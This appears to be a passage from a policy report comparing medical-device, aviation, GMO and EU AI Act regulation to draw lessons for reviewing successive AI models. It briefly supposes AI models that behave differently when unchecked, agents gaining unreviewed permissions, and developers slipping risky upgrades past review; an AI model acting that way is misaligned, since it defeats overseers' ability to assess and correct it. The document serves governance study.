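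The harm extended beyond one company's product. *Delays and Difficulties in Assessing Metal-on-Metal Hip Implants* (Rising, Reynolds and Sedrakyan, 2012) reports that more than 500,000 Americans received metal-on-metal hips. One type failed in nearly half of patients within six years.

The trial needed for full approval would probably have caught the problem with the ASR XL, whatever its cause, but nobody had to run it. Comparing a 13% rate with a 3% rate takes only about 110 patients in each group, but the researchers would have had to follow them for five years. A shorter trial would have needed more patients, or an early warning sign such as metal in the blood. The ancestry study does not establish how much of the excess came from any single step in the chain, so one bad design choice may have contributed more than the slow accumulation of changes.

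Researchers call the slow version "predicate creep". *Identification of predicate creep under the 510(k) process*, a case study of a surgical robot, describes a cycle in which the FDA clears devices whose materials, power sources or target parts of the body differ slightly from those of their predicates. Surgical meshes, which support weak tissue, have also been cleared through chains of predicates. *The regulatory ancestral network of surgical meshes* found no clinical data in the public summaries for the 11 meshes with more than 100 descendants each, meaning later devices whose clearance traces back to them. The mesh with the most descendants, 183, was on the market before 1976.

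### Building on recalled devices

Two studies published together examined what happens when a predicate turns out to be faulty. *Use of Recalled Devices in New Device Authorizations* (2023) looked at 156 cleared devices that were subject to a Class I recall between 2017 and 2021. Class I is the FDA's most serious category, for faults that are highly likely to cause serious injury or death. Of the 127 devices whose predicates the researchers could identify, 56 (44%) had relied on a predicate that also had a Class I recall.

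Of the 156 recalled devices, 104 had served as predicates for 265 later devices, and almost half of those 104 had a descendant that underwent a Class I recall. Devices cleared on the basis of a recalled predicate were 6.4 times as likely to undergo a Class I recall as matched devices (95% confidence interval, 3.6 to 11.4).

The 44% figure describes devices that went wrong, and most makers do not build on recalled products. *Association Between Regulatory Submission Characteristics and Recalls of Medical Devices* (2023) covered 35,176 devices that the FDA cleared from 2003 to 2018. By the end of 2020, 11.4% had been recalled, in either Class I or the less serious Class II. About 94% had cited no predicate with an ongoing recall. The 0.8% that cited predicates with three or more ongoing recalls were 9.3 percentage points more likely to be recalled than devices whose predicates had none, an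 increase equal to about four-fifths of the average recall rate.

Neither study shows that a recalled predicate causes the next recall. Some technologies are risky and will produce recalls in both generations. A maker that repairs a faulty pump may also reasonably cite the faulty version as the new pump's predicate. Still, a ratio of 6.4 against matched devices is large enough that a reviewer should treat a recalled predicate as a warning.

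In the larger study, devices whose newest predicate was older had slightly fewer recalls, a difference of 0.8 percentage points for each standard deviation of age. This matters for fast-moving products. One plausible explanation is that an older predicate has had more time for its faults to show.

### The 2011 verdict and the case for the route

The Institute of Medicine's committee concluded in 2011 that the FDA should stop investing in 510(k) and gather the information it needed to design a replacement. The committee thought better administration could never turn a comparison with a previously cleared device into an evaluation of safety. Congress has not replaced 510(k), which in 2026 was still the main way for medical devices to reach the American market.

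The committee did not think the country faced a public-health crisis from unsafe devices. Doctors had used the older devices for decades, which gave some confidence in them. But the committee found that information about devices already on sale was too poor to show how much harm they did, which weakens its reassurance. It also could not determine whether the route helped or hindered innovation, because nobody had collected the data.

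The case for 510(k) rests largely on speed and cost. The FDA clears thousands of devices a year this way, and requiring a clinical trial for each would delay many useful products and overwhelm the agency. Its standard fee in the 2025 financial year was $24,335 for a 510(k) filing and $540,783 for a full approval application, and the trials behind an approval usually cost far more than the fee. For a new version of a well-understood thermometer or wheelchair, most of that spending would produce very little new knowledge.

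Defenders can also point to low rates of serious failure. *Risk of Recall Among Plastic Surgery Devices* (Dhawan, Boric and colleagues, 2026) found that companies had recalled 6.2% of 3,194 cleared plastic surgery devices, and that only 0.3% had Class I recalls. About 1% of all FDA-authorised devices undergo Class I recalls, but researchers quoted in Cardiovascular Business' *Most recalled cardiovascular devices gained FDA approval* note that those recalls affect millions of patients and take years to resolve.

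*Risk of Recall Among Medical Devices* (Dubin, Simon and colleagues, 2021) reviewed 28,556 devices and found that fully approved devices had 2.7 times the recall hazard of cleared ones, and 7.3 times the hazard of a high-risk recall. The devices that need approval are the riskiest to begin with, so these figures don't mean that stricter review makes devices more dangerous. They do suggest that the FDA's sorting mostly works, and that lighter review mostly goes to products that can do less damage. Nearly all reviewed devices come through 510(k), so it is unsurprising that 97% of the recalled devices in the study did too.

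### When a maker changes its own device

A maker that modifies a cleared device must first decide whether it needs a new clearance. Federal regulations require one if the change "could significantly affect the safety or effectiveness of the device" or is a major change to the intended use. The FDA's *Deciding When to Submit a 510(k) for a Change* (2017) explains how to apply these criteria to physical devices and their labels, and a companion document covers software.

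The maker lists the new risks and the changes in existing ones, makes an initial decision about whether the change needs a new filing, and checks that decision with routine tests. If a test gives an unexpected result, the maker should reconsider. If the maker has already judged the change significant, good test results do not remove the need for a filing. If the maker decides that no filing is necessary, it records its reasoning. An FDA inspector can later ask to see that record, but nobody outside the company reviews the decision beforehand.

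A maker probably needs a new clearance even for a redesign meant to make a device significantly safer, because a change large enough to help could also do harm. Moving a device from prescription to over-the-counter sale also usually requires a new filing, even if the device itself stays the same, because ordinary people may use it less safely than professionals do. Moving a device from over-the-counter to prescription sale usually does not require one.

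The rules for medical devices include a check on small changes that the rules for approved drugs lack. A device maker must compare each modified version with the one the FDA most recently cleared, rather than with the last one it shipped, and must file again once the cumulative effect crosses the threshold. In the earlier example of creeping risk, each AI upgrade added 0.2 percentage points to the probability of a catastrophe, just too little to trigger a review. Under the device rule, the second upgrade would trigger one, because the total increase since the last clearance would be 0.4 points.

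However, clearing that upgrade would reset the baseline. The developer could record the third upgrade in its files but would have to submit the fourth for review. Over five upgrades, the total probability would rise from 0.1% to 1.1%, and the developer would face two reviews, each comparing the new model with an earlier one.

Where to set the threshold is also a political question. Sidley's *US FDA Issues Final Guidance on Changes* (2017) recounts that the FDA tried to update its advice in 2011. Companies objected that the draft would enormously increase the number of filings, and in 2012 Congress took the unusual step of withdrawing it by law. When the FDA issued the final version in 2017, it said it was not significantly changing its policy.

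### Authorising changes in advance

Software that learns from data can change much more often than an artificial hip or a pump. In 2022 Congress let the FDA authorise a "predetermined change control plan", which sets out future changes to a device, when it first reviews the device. The maker can then release those changes without new filings, as long as it follows the plan. The FDA's current guidance on these plans for AI-enabled devices is *Marketing Submission Recommendations for a Predetermined Change Control Plan* (August 2025).

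A plan describes the specific changes, explains how the maker will develop, test and release them, and assesses their benefits and risks. Suppose a company sells software that looks for tumours in chest scans. Its plan might say that the company will retrain the software on scans from new models of scanner, test each version on a fixed number of scans that the software has never processed, and release it only if it finds at least 92% of the tumours and raises no more false alarms than before. The maker has to set the pass mark before it knows the result, which makes it harder to explain away a disappointing score.

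Baumhardt (2025) notes in *Small Change* that planned changes must stay within the device's intended use and that a plan should contain only a limited number of them. The statute, *Title 21—Food and Drugs § 360e–4*, requires the device to be safe and effective without any of the planned changes. It also requires a cleared device to remain substantially equivalent to its predicate after the changes.

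A significant change outside the plan will probably need a new filing, according to Innolitics' *Marketing Submission Recommendations for a Predetermined Change Control Plan* (2024), a transcript of the previous version of the FDA's advice. Selling a device that departs from its plan would generally be illegal, and the government could seize it or seek a court order. Rewriting the plan usually needs a new filing too. Updates within the plan, however, can happen automatically, with no person approving each one.

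The statute also says that another device can use only the original version as its predicate, without the changes the maker later made under the plan. This prevents a company from changing a product under one plan and then using the changed product as the starting point for the next. But if the maker later gets a new clearance for the updated device, that version becomes an eligible predicate, and the 2024 guidance adds that the FDA does not intend to re-examine changes the maker made in line with the plan.

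### The Boeing 737 MAX

The Boeing 737 is a closer parallel to a series of AI models than medical devices are, because its chain of comparisons stays within one company's product line, while a device's chain can run through many companies. The US Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) certified the first 737 in 1967. The House Committee on Transportation and Infrastructure's *The Boeing 737 MAX Aircraft* (2020) counts the MAX as the twelfth derivative of that design. In March 2017 the FAA approved the MAX by amending the existing type certificate, which certifies a design as airworthy, rather than issuing a new one.

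With an amended certificate, the maker does not have to prove again what it has already proved about unchanged parts. The FAA's "changed product rule" limits this by requiring, in principle, that a changed aircraft meet the safety standards in force when the maker applies. But the maker can use older standards if the change is not significant, for areas the change does not affect, or where meeting the new standard would be impractical or would add little safety. Boeing used the impracticality exception to keep an older system for alerting pilots to faults.

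On paper this is stricter than 510(k), because the starting point is current standards rather than an earlier product. The rule also requires the FAA to consider each change together with relevant earlier changes, and a sufficiently extensive redesign needs a new certificate. These requirements did not prevent the MAX's problems, which involved a change Boeing made during certification.

The MAX's engines were larger and mounted further forward than those on earlier 737s, which changed how the aircraft handled when its nose was high. Boeing wanted it to handle like its predecessor, partly so that airlines could avoid expensive simulator training. It therefore added the Maneuvering Characteristics Augmentation System (MCAS), software that pushed the nose down by moving the horizontal stabiliser, the small wing at the tail. In 2016, after flight tests, Boeing made the software much more powerful.

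| | MCAS as first assessed | MCAS as it entered service |
| --- | --- | --- |
| When it could act | In unusual high-speed manoeuvres | Also at low speed, when the aircraft approached a stall |
| What set it off | A high nose angle together with high g-force | A high nose angle alone, according to one sensor |
| Most it could move the stabiliser at a time | 0.6 degrees | 2.5 degrees |

The later version could therefore move the stabiliser about four times as far, based on data from a single sensor, and could do so again after the pilot corrected it. Boeing reassessed the hazard and kept its earlier rating, but the safety assessment it had given the FAA still described the weaker version. The transportation department's inspector general later found that FAA flight-test staff knew of the change but key certification engineers did not. The officials who set training requirements did not know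 of it either, and they left MCAS out of those requirements.

In October 2018, a faulty sensor reading led MCAS to push down the nose of a Lion Air plane repeatedly until it crashed into the sea off Indonesia. In March 2019, the same thing happened to an Ethiopian Airlines plane near Addis Ababa. The crashes killed 189 and 157 people, according to Lincoln Daily News' *Boeing, FAA failures to blame for 737 MAX crashes*, and regulators then grounded the MAX worldwide.

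### What the inquiries found and what Congress changed

The House committee investigated for 18 months. JURIST's *House committee finds failings at Boeing and FAA in 737 MAX probe* (2020) reports that the committee blamed pressure to keep up with Airbus, faulty assumptions about design and performance, concealment by Boeing, conflicts of interest, and Boeing's influence over its regulator. The conflicts of interest arose because the FAA delegates much of its work. Plane & Pilot's *House Transportation Committee Slams Boeing And FAA In 737 Max Debacle* explains that Boeing employees did certification work for the agency, and that Boeing withheld crucial information about MCAS from the FAA, airlines and pilots.

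Boeing wrongly assumed that pilots who had never heard of MCAS would recognise a malfunction and counteract it within seconds. The US National Transportation Safety Board found that Boeing had tested pilots' reactions to an unwanted movement of the stabiliser, but without the other alarms that a broken sensor would set off at the same time. The real crews had to diagnose the problem while the control column shook and the speed and altitude readings conflicted.

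The Joint Authorities Technical Review, an international panel of aviation regulators, focused on how the FAA had assessed the changes. It concluded in 2019 that nobody had evaluated MCAS as a complete function, because Boeing had spread the information across separate documents and groups of officials. The panel recommended that the FAA assess every change for its effect on the whole aircraft and decide when an old design can no longer support modern safety standards.

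Not every inquiry blamed the amended certificate. An expert committee appointed by the transportation secretary reported in January 2020 that a new certificate would not have brought more rigorous scrutiny or produced a safer aircraft. The committee had a point, because the same officials could have missed the same change if Boeing had applied for a new certificate and then strengthened MCAS without updating the assessment. The amended certificate still mattered indirectly, because Boeing benefited commercially from calling the MAX another 737 and so had a reason to play down anything that made the aircraft look new.

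The Aircraft Certification, Safety, and Accountability Act, which became law in December 2020, deals mainly with this flow of information. Manufacturers must disclose safety-critical information to the FAA, including details of systems that can move the aircraft without a command from the pilot. They must also report later changes to the design or analysis that would materially alter what they have submitted. The FAA may not delegate findings about critical design features until it has examined the assumptions behind them. The Act also gave the agency more control over the company employees who act on its behalf, and told it to revise its approach to amended certificates along the lines the international panel had proposed.

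The law also limited inherited approvals. After two years, the FAA could no longer certify an airliner that lacked a modern system for alerting the crew. Two more versions of the MAX, the 7 and the 10, were still awaiting certification when the deadline arrived in December 2022. This was the first time the deadline would have blocked a major product, and Congress exempted both versions on condition that Boeing made other safety improvements across the MAX fleet.

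### Successive versions of an AI model

If AI developers could use a route like 510(k), much would depend on what counts as a different question of safety. A slightly more accurate version of a chatbot raises the same questions as the original. But a model that can work unsupervised in a company's computer systems for a day raises new ones, such as whether it follows its instructions when nobody is checking, even if its design closely resembles the chatbot's. Regulators would have to write these questions down in advance, because a developer that chooses its own predicate will tend to choose one that makes its new model look familiar. Regulators would also find similarity harder to judge for AI models than for medical devices. An engineer can compare the materials and power supply of two pumps, but two AI models of the same size and design can behave very differently.

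The history of the ASR hip is a reason to keep chains of comparison short. A regulator could require any baseline model to have passed a full assessment, so that every release would be at most one comparison away from direct evidence. The EU's shortcut for similar AI models uses a version of this rule. The rule would require more full assessments than 510(k) does, but far fewer than requiring one for every release.

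A new model can also inherit faults from an older one, because developers often start from the old model's weights or train the new model on its answers. A regulator that found a dangerous flaw in one model would therefore need to know which later models came from it and have the power to reopen their clearances. Decades of use gave the Institute of Medicine some confidence in old devices, but a model that its developer replaces after a few months has a much shorter record, which makes its safety harder to judge.

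Change control plans would suit the more predictable upgrades. A developer might get advance permission to fine-tune a model for legal work if its scores on tests of dangerous biological knowledge stayed below a set threshold, or to cut prices as long as use stayed below a set volume. The plans would be poorly suited to a new training run, because the developer can't list abilities it doesn't yet know the model will have. Even for fine-tuning, a plan can't be more reliable than its tests, and tests for catastrophic harm are much weaker than tests for missed tumours.

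The MCAS story applies most directly to AI agents whose permissions grow. Suppose a developer assesses a model that is allowed to suggest changes to a bank's software, and concludes that it is safe because an engineer reads every suggestion. Later, the bank lets the same model install changes by itself. A comparison of the two versions would find no difference, because the weights are identical, but the engineer now sees each change only after it has taken effect. To catch this, a rule would have to require a new assessment whenever the limits on what a model may do are relaxed, and require the developer to send it to the officials who relied on the old one.

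## European precaution: genetically modified crops

European law has at times exempted genetically modified products from full authorisation because they resemble conventional ones. From 1997 a company could sell some foods made from genetically modified crops by notifying the authorities that they were equivalent to ordinary food. In 2003 the European Union (EU) began to require full authorisation instead. In 2026 it adopted a law that will again allow exemptions based on similarity, this time for many gene-edited plants.

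The precautionary principle underlies much of this law. It holds that a lack of scientific certainty is no reason to delay protection against serious harm. Its supporters disagree about who must prove what.

### Weak and strong precaution

The best-known version of the precautionary principle is Principle 15 of the Rio Declaration, which governments adopted at a United Nations conference in 1992. It states that where there are threats of serious or irreversible damage, "lack of full scientific certainty ..." for postponing cost-effective measures to protect the environment. This is a weak version because a government can still decline to act for other reasons, such as cost, and nobody has to prove that a product is safe.

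Strong versions of the precautionary principle put the burden of proof on whoever introduces the risk. According to edie's *Europe accused of undemocratic revision of the precautionary principle*, the European Environmental Bureau, a federation of environmental groups, wanted governments to act on reasonable suspicion of harm and to make a product's proponents carry the burden of proof. The European Parliamentary Research Service (2015) found no universally accepted definition of the principle, but reported that most experts do not think it requires bans or a reversed burden of proof.

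Under the European Commission's *Communication from the Commission on the precautionary principle* (2000), officials must identify a potentially harmful effect, evaluate the science as fully as they can, and find that the risk is still uncertain before they invoke the principle. Any restriction must be proportionate and consistent with similar measures, and officials must weigh the costs and benefits of acting against those of not acting. A restriction is provisional but has no fixed end date. It lasts until the science improves, so a company cannot just wait for it to expire.

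Medicines, pesticides and food additives need approval before sale. The law reverses the burden of proof for these products, treating a substance as hazardous until businesses do the scientific work to show otherwise. If the health risk remains too uncertain to evaluate, the substance stays off the market, except for tests. EUR-Lex's official summary, *The precautionary principle*, explains that for most other products, consumers and their associations must demonstrate the danger. The Commission accepted that regulators could reverse this burden case by case, but rejected doing so as a general rule.

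Hathcock (2000), of a food supplement trade association, objected in *The Precautionary Principle* that "proof of safety" is an impossible demand to make of a new food. Literal proof is impossible, but drug companies regularly meet a lower standard.

### How much evidence a regulator needs

In 1998 the EU withdrew permission for four antibiotics that farmers added to feed to make animals grow faster. Doctors also used these antibiotics to treat infections, and officials feared that resistance would pass from animals to people. Pfizer, the world's only producer of one of them, virginiamycin, challenged the ban in court. The company could point out that the EU's own scientific committee had found no immediate risk to public health in Denmark, which had already banned the drug in feed. The committee had written that a full risk assessment would need figures on how much resistance spreads from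 livestock.

The Court of First Instance upheld the ban in September 2002. Segnana (2002), in *The Precautionary Principle*, explains that under the judgment regulators may not act on "a purely hypothetical approach to the risk, founded on mere conjecture", but they do not need conclusive evidence that the risk is real. They also do not have to wait for the harm to occur, which mattered here because antibiotic resistance is virtually irreversible. They may depart from their scientists' advice if they give reasons of comparable scientific quality. The court left political institutions to decide what level of risk is acceptable, since scientific advisers have no democratic mandate.

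For a product already on sale, the burden is split much as it is when the FDA withdraws a drug. The regulator must produce some real evidence of danger, but the manufacturer loses if that evidence is inconclusive. If the same test applied to AI, a regulator could probably have restricted Claude Mythos 5.1 by citing the two chemistry experts who rated its help highly, but it could not have done so by citing a scenario for which nobody had any evidence.

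### From notification to authorisation

In 1993 the OECD, an organisation of mostly wealthy countries, proposed assessing modified foods by "substantial equivalence", a term also used in American medical device law. A company would, for example, compare the nutrients, natural toxins and allergens in modified maize with those in ordinary maize, then investigate any differences.

The EU's 1997 novel foods regulation used this method to exempt some foods from authorisation. A food that contained a modified organism, such as a fresh tomato, still needed authorisation. But refined oil or flour made from a modified crop could by default go on sale as soon as the company notified the Commission, if the product was substantially equivalent to an existing food in composition, nutritional value, metabolism, intended use and level of undesirable substances. To show this, the company needed either generally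 recognised evidence or a favourable opinion from one national food authority.

Italy challenged this arrangement in 2000 by suspending the sale of foods from four types of modified maize because they contained traces of the new proteins. The European Court of Justice ruled in 2003 that foods with such traces could count as equivalent unless scientists could identify a danger to health from existing knowledge. A country could still restrict such a food provisionally if it had evidence of a risk that was more than hypothetical.

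Later in 2003 the EU ended notification for modified foods. Companies now had to show that a modified food would not harm people, animals or the environment, mislead consumers, or be nutritionally worse than the food it replaced. The new regulation's preamble describes substantial equivalence as a key step in assessing safety, but not a safety assessment in itself. Assessors still compare the modified crop with a conventional one, but only as part of a wider assessment. In 2011 the Institute of Medicine reached much the same view of substantial equivalence for medical devices.

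An application goes through these steps:

1. The company submits its studies, and a method for detecting the modified crop, through a national authority.
2. The European Food Safety Authority assesses the risk. It aims to finish within six months, but the clock stops whenever it asks for more data.
3. The Commission has three months to propose a decision.
4. The member states vote. If there is no qualified majority for or against the proposal, they vote again in an appeal committee. If that vote is also deadlocked, the Commission may decide by itself.
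5. An authorisation lasts ten years, after which the company must apply to renew it.

Officially, European approval takes about nine months, plus the time needed for the votes. Smart, Blum and Wesseler found in *Trends in Approval Times for Genetically Engineered Crops* (2017) that European approvals from 1996 to 2015 took an average of 1,763 days, almost five years. American approvals from 1998 onwards averaged 2,467 days, but that figure includes field trials, so it does not show that the American regulator was slower.

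The EU has authorised dozens of modified crops for import as food and animal feed, but European farmers grow only one commercially, an insect-resistant maize called MON 810 that the EU first authorised in 1998. Member states rarely reach a qualified majority on modified crops. When they don't, the Commission usually authorises imports but has been much less willing to authorise planting, which largely explains the difference. The company Pioneer applied in 2001 to have another insect-resistant maize grown in Europe. In 2014, 19 of the 28 governments opposed it, which was not enough to reject it, but the Commission still did not approve it. Since 2015, individual countries have also been able to ban cultivation on their own territory.

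There is little evidence that these long reviews prevented harm. The US National Academies' *Genetically Engineered Crops* (2016) found no substantiated evidence that food from modified crops was less safe than other food. This suggests the delays did little to make the submitted crops safer, although strict rules may have discouraged companies from developing riskier ones.

### The 2026 law on edited plants

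Newer gene-editing techniques can change a plant's DNA at a chosen place without adding genes from an unrelated species. In 2018 the Court of Justice ruled that plants edited this way count as genetically modified organisms. EU law already exempted an older method, in which breeders expose seeds to radiation or chemicals to cause random mutations, because of its long safety record. A plant with one small, deliberate change therefore needed full authorisation, even though plants with thousands of random changes did not. Laboratories cannot always distinguish an edit from a natural mutation, which makes the rule hard to enforce.

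The European Parliament and Council's *Regulation on plants obtained by certain new genomic techniques and their products* (2026) divides edited plants into two categories. Category 1 plants count as equivalent to conventional plants, and the rules for modified organisms do not apply to them. To qualify, a plant must meet these conditions:

- Each targeted edit may replace or insert up to 20 nucleotides, the units that make up DNA, or delete any number of them.
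- A breeder may insert longer sequences only if they come from the plant's own species or one it can be crossed with. The insertion generally may not interrupt one of the plant's own genes.
- A sequence that codes for a protein may contain at most three targeted edits.
- The plant may have at most 20 changes of all kinds for each copy of its genome.
- The intended traits may not include tolerance to herbicides or the production of a known insecticide.

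The limit on the total number of changes is 20 per copy of the genome, which makes it 40 for maize, with two copies, and 120 for bread wheat, with six.

A company must show that its plant meets the criteria for category 1. For a product about to go on sale, the European Food Safety Authority has 30 working days to give its view, and the Commission has another 30 to prepare a decision. The plant cannot be sold in category 1 without a favourable decision. The burden of proof and the default are therefore the same as under full authorisation, but the company only has to prove equivalence. Checking a plant's status "does not involve any risk assessment", because lawmakers have already judged that plants in this category carry risks comparable to those of conventional plants. Every other edited plant falls into category 2 and still needs authorisation, though regulators can ask for less data when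 the changes are familiar.

According to the European Commission, the law entered into force on 16 July 2026 but will apply only from 17 July 2028, and edited plants remain under the older rules until then. Before the law applies, the Commission must adopt detailed rules on what companies have to submit, and it collected evidence for them in September. The European Parliament's *New genomic techniques for plants to boost innovation in sustainable agriculture* (2026) presents the law as a way to get plants that resist pests and a changing climate, yield more and need fewer pesticides.

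Regulators can easily check a limit on the number of changes, but the number is a poor measure of risk. Changing a single nucleotide can make a plant tolerate a herbicide. The list of excluded traits partly corrects for this, but it covers only traits the breeder intended.

The conventional plants that serve as the baseline are not always safe either. American breeders produced the Lenape potato by ordinary crossing, but it was taken off the market in about 1970 because it contained too much of a natural toxin. EU law might catch a similar plant in category 1. It treats a food as novel, and requires a risk assessment, if the food's composition has changed enough to affect its nutritional value or its level of undesirable substances.

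### Where gradual risk escapes

The new law is stricter about repeated editing than the American rule for medical devices, which resets the baseline each time the FDA clears a modified device. A breeder who edits a category 1 plant again must have it checked again, and the limits apply to all the changes in the finished plant. If a company adds eight changes per genome copy in each round, the plant has 16 after the second round, but the third brings it to 24 and puts it in category 2.

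Breeders can get around the limit by crossing plants. Once a plant has category 1 status, its offspring from conventional breeding keep that status without a new check. A breeder could cross two such plants, each with a different set of 20 changes per genome copy, and breed a line that has all 40. Editing the same 40 changes directly into one plant would require full authorisation. Further crosses could raise the number again.

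The European Parliament and Council reasoned that the offspring of plants equivalent to conventional ones should be treated as conventional too. Ordinary breeding also combines many genetic differences, and breeders discard plants that turn out badly, so the danger is probably small. But the law treats the combinations as safe without requiring tests. Under the older, stricter rules, a company that crosses two authorised modified crops must apply again for the combined plant.

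An AI regulator that approved components separately could also miss dangerous combinations. It might approve a protein-design model because the model cannot make proteins, and a laboratory robot because the robot cannot design them, even though a customer could connect the two.

Products already on the market also get less scrutiny as time passes. A category 2 authorisation normally becomes permanent at its first renewal. Authorities can reassess the plant if new information appears, but no further renewal requires them to look for it. This matters for risks that depend on scale. A single field of herbicide-tolerant maize is unlikely to cause a serious weed problem, but resistant weeds are much more likely to spread if thousands of farms grow the same maize and spray the same herbicide every year.

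Exemptions for whole categories are also hard to reverse. The Commission can adjust the criteria for category 1, but only to reflect new evidence about changes that occur in nature or through conventional breeding. If exempt plants caused unexpected harm, the EU would have to rely on emergency measures or amend the law.

### Sunstein's objection

The legal scholar Cass Sunstein argues in *Laws of Fear* (2005) that strong precaution is incoherent because it rules out every option, including inaction. A government that must forbid anything that might cause serious harm must forbid modified crops, because they might damage health or the environment. But it must also forbid the ban, because some people might go hungry without the crops. In Sunstein's view, people find the principle useful only because they notice some risks and overlook others, and they tend to pay more attention to the risks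 of new technologies than to familiar dangers.

Scientists modified Golden Rice to supply vitamin A, a lack of which blinds and kills children in poor countries. In 2024 a Philippine appeals court revoked the permit for growing the rice until government agencies submitted proof of its safety. The court was protecting people from a possible harm, but its decision left children exposed to the known harm of vitamin A deficiency unless supplements or other foods reached them.

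One reply is that strong precaution can be a rule about the burden of proof rather than a rule against risk. A new product then stays off the market until someone shows it is safe. This avoids the contradiction, but only by ignoring the harm caused by keeping the product off the market. The outcome also depends on which option counts as new. Advocates of Golden Rice could just as well call the ban the intervention and demand proof that the ban is safe.

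A better reply limits precaution to catastrophic or irreversible harm. Sunstein himself supports a version of this. In *A Core Precautionary Principle* (2006), the philosopher Stephen Gardiner sets out three conditions under which it makes sense to choose the option whose worst outcome is least bad: there are no reliable probabilities for the outcomes, the people deciding care little about what they would gain by taking the risk, and the riskier options could have unacceptable outcomes. Gardiner adds that the feared outcomes must be realistic, which resembles the rule against conjecture in the Pfizer case.

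Under these conditions, precaution does not support the ban on Golden Rice, because parents whose children lack vitamin A care a great deal about the gain. It supports restricting antibiotics in feed more strongly, because the benefit was somewhat faster growth in livestock and the risk was losing a treatment for serious infections.

The narrower principle can still produce contradictions if both options might lead to catastrophe. A ban on a new energy source might prevent a disaster at a plant but worsen climate change. Irreversibility does not settle such cases, because a death caused by delay is as permanent as one caused by a product. Precaution gives useful guidance when the evidence for catastrophe is much stronger for one option, but when the evidence is about equal, regulators have to compare probabilities and losses.

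### The Statement on Superintelligence

Among AI cases, superintelligence seems to fit the narrower principle best. The Future of Life Institute, a nonprofit, published the Statement on Superintelligence on 22 October 2025, according to Bloomberg's *Prince Harry, Geoffrey Hinton Call for AI Superintelligence Ban* (2025). The statement calls for "a prohibition on the development of superintelligence" until there is both broad scientific consensus that development will be safe and controllable and strong public buy-in. Center for AI Safety's *AI Safety Newsletter 65* counted more than 50,000 signatories, including five Nobel laureates.

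Signatories disagree about what the Statement calls for. One described it in Asia Times as an unequivocal call for a global ban. *Prominent Scientists, Faith Leaders, Policymakers and Artists Call for a Prohibition* (Hardin, 2026) quotes the computer scientist Stuart Russell as saying it was "not a ban or even a moratorium in the usual sense", only a proposal to require adequate safety measures. Russell's description would fit an approval system, but the Statement is stricter because it gives individual developers no way to apply for approval.

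It also does not name anyone to decide whether there is a consensus. Surveys of researchers could help measure it, but somebody would have to choose whom to ask and how much agreement is enough. *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence*, by Scher, Abecassis and colleagues, cites a 2023 survey of people at leading AI conferences. Asked about a future in which AI outperforms humans at every task, 38% of respondents gave at least a 10% chance of an extremely bad outcome, such as human extinction. Most respondents therefore put the chance below 10%, but hardly anyone would call that a consensus that the technology is safe.

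Gathering the evidence would be difficult too. Drug companies can run small trials before approval, and the Commission's 2000 communication allows tests of substances that nobody may yet sell. Testing a superintelligence could itself cause a catastrophe, so researchers would have to extrapolate from weaker systems. They would also need funding. A drug company pays for its trials because it alone can sell the drug if they succeed, whereas research that lifted a general prohibition would benefit every developer.

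Public support is easier to measure, but it raises the same problem of who decides. In the institute's American poll, 64% agreed that nobody should develop superintelligence until scientists agree it is safe and controllable, and 5% supported the current lack of regulation. The institute's president, Max Tegmark, concluded that "95% of Americans don't want a race to superintelligence", which counts everyone who did not support the status quo as an opponent of the race. A developer could interpret a favourable poll just as generously. The Statement also does not specify whether one country's public could consent to a risk that everyone would share.

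The requirement for both consensus and public support has a good precedent in the Pfizer judgment, which left scientists to assess the risk and political institutions to decide how much to accept. An international body could divide the work in the same way, with a scientific panel reporting on safety and governments voting on whether to lift the prohibition. But governments have deadlocked in votes on modified crops, so the body's founders would also have to decide what happens in a deadlock.

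Small steps are a harder problem because the prohibition applies to superintelligence, not the models that lead up to it. The definition of superintelligence is also unsettled. Hardin defines it as AI that can outperform all humans at most cognitive tasks, while the preamble to the Statement describes AI that significantly outperforms them at essentially all such tasks. A model that outperformed everyone at 60% of cognitive tasks would meet only Hardin's definition.

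Mowshowitz, who signed the Statement, interprets it in *New Statement Calls For Not Building Superintelligence For Now* (2025) as forbidding any action with a substantial chance of directly causing superintelligence. This rule would apply before anyone knew that a model was superintelligent, but it can still miss risk that accumulates. If "substantial" means 5%, and each of ten successive training runs has a 2% chance of producing superintelligence, the rule would forbid none of them, even though the chance that at least one produces it is about 18% (1 − 0.98¹⁰). The rule also depends on who makes the estimate. Mowshowitz points out that the Statement's loudest critics do not expect superintelligence within a few years, so by their own forecasts a reasonable prohibition would barely affect them in that time. A developer who shared their view could keep training larger models and believe it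 was complying.

Scher and colleagues, who work at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, propose a fixed limit instead. Under an agreement led by the United States and China, nobody could train a model using more than 10²⁴ computing operations. Training runs between 10²² and 10²⁴ would need approval and monitoring, and smaller ones would need neither. These rules would apply regardless of how closely a new model resembled its predecessor. The limit is strict, since DeepSeek-R1, a Chinese model from early 2025, took about four times as much computing as the agreement would allow.

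But better algorithms let developers get more from the same computing. If the computing needed for a given capability halved every year, after five years a training run at the limit would be as capable as one 32 times as large today. Scher and colleagues therefore also want to restrict research that advances AI towards superintelligence, and to allow changes to the limits. They acknowledge that their plan would give up beneficial capabilities and create some risk of authoritarian abuse, but they consider the risks of racing ahead worse.

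Sunstein's objection applies less to this plan than to a ban on modified crops, because people could keep using existing AI. The plan's supporters can argue that the world would lose only the additional benefits of stronger systems. Opponents would reply that those benefits might include cures for fatal diseases, which people care about a great deal, so Gardiner's second condition fails. The plan also exempts existing models, so companies could still give them new tools, run them for longer and use them more widely, and a limit on training would not require anyone to assess the added risk.

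## The EU's rules for general-purpose AI models

The EU's AI Act requires developers of the most capable AI models to assess and reduce the models' risks, but not to get permission before release. Unlike a genetically modified crop, which the EU must authorise before it can be sold, a frontier model can go on sale as soon as its developer decides the risk is acceptable. It is then up to the European Commission to act if it disagrees.

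The Act's strictest duties for general-purpose models apply to those with "systemic risk", meaning large-scale risk specific to the most advanced capabilities. The developer must test such a model, assess and reduce its risks, report serious incidents and ensure adequate cybersecurity.

### Which models the duties cover

A model is in this category if its capabilities match or exceed those of the most advanced models. The Act presumes that they do if training took more than 10²⁵ computing operations. The European Commission's *Guidelines on the scope of the obligations for general-purpose AI models* (2025) explains that a developer should estimate the amount of computing before the main training run begins, and must notify the Commission within two weeks of learning that the model will cross the threshold. The Commission can therefore know about a model before its training has finished.

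The developer can try to rebut the presumption when it notifies the Commission, but it has the burden of proof. It must present substantiated arguments "manifestly calling into question" the presumption, such as actual or forecast benchmark results. Filters and other safeguards don't count, because the Commission regards them as ways of managing a systemic risk that the model still poses. The duties continue to apply while the Commission considers the arguments. If it accepts them, the duties end, but the developer must notify the Commission again if the facts change substantially.

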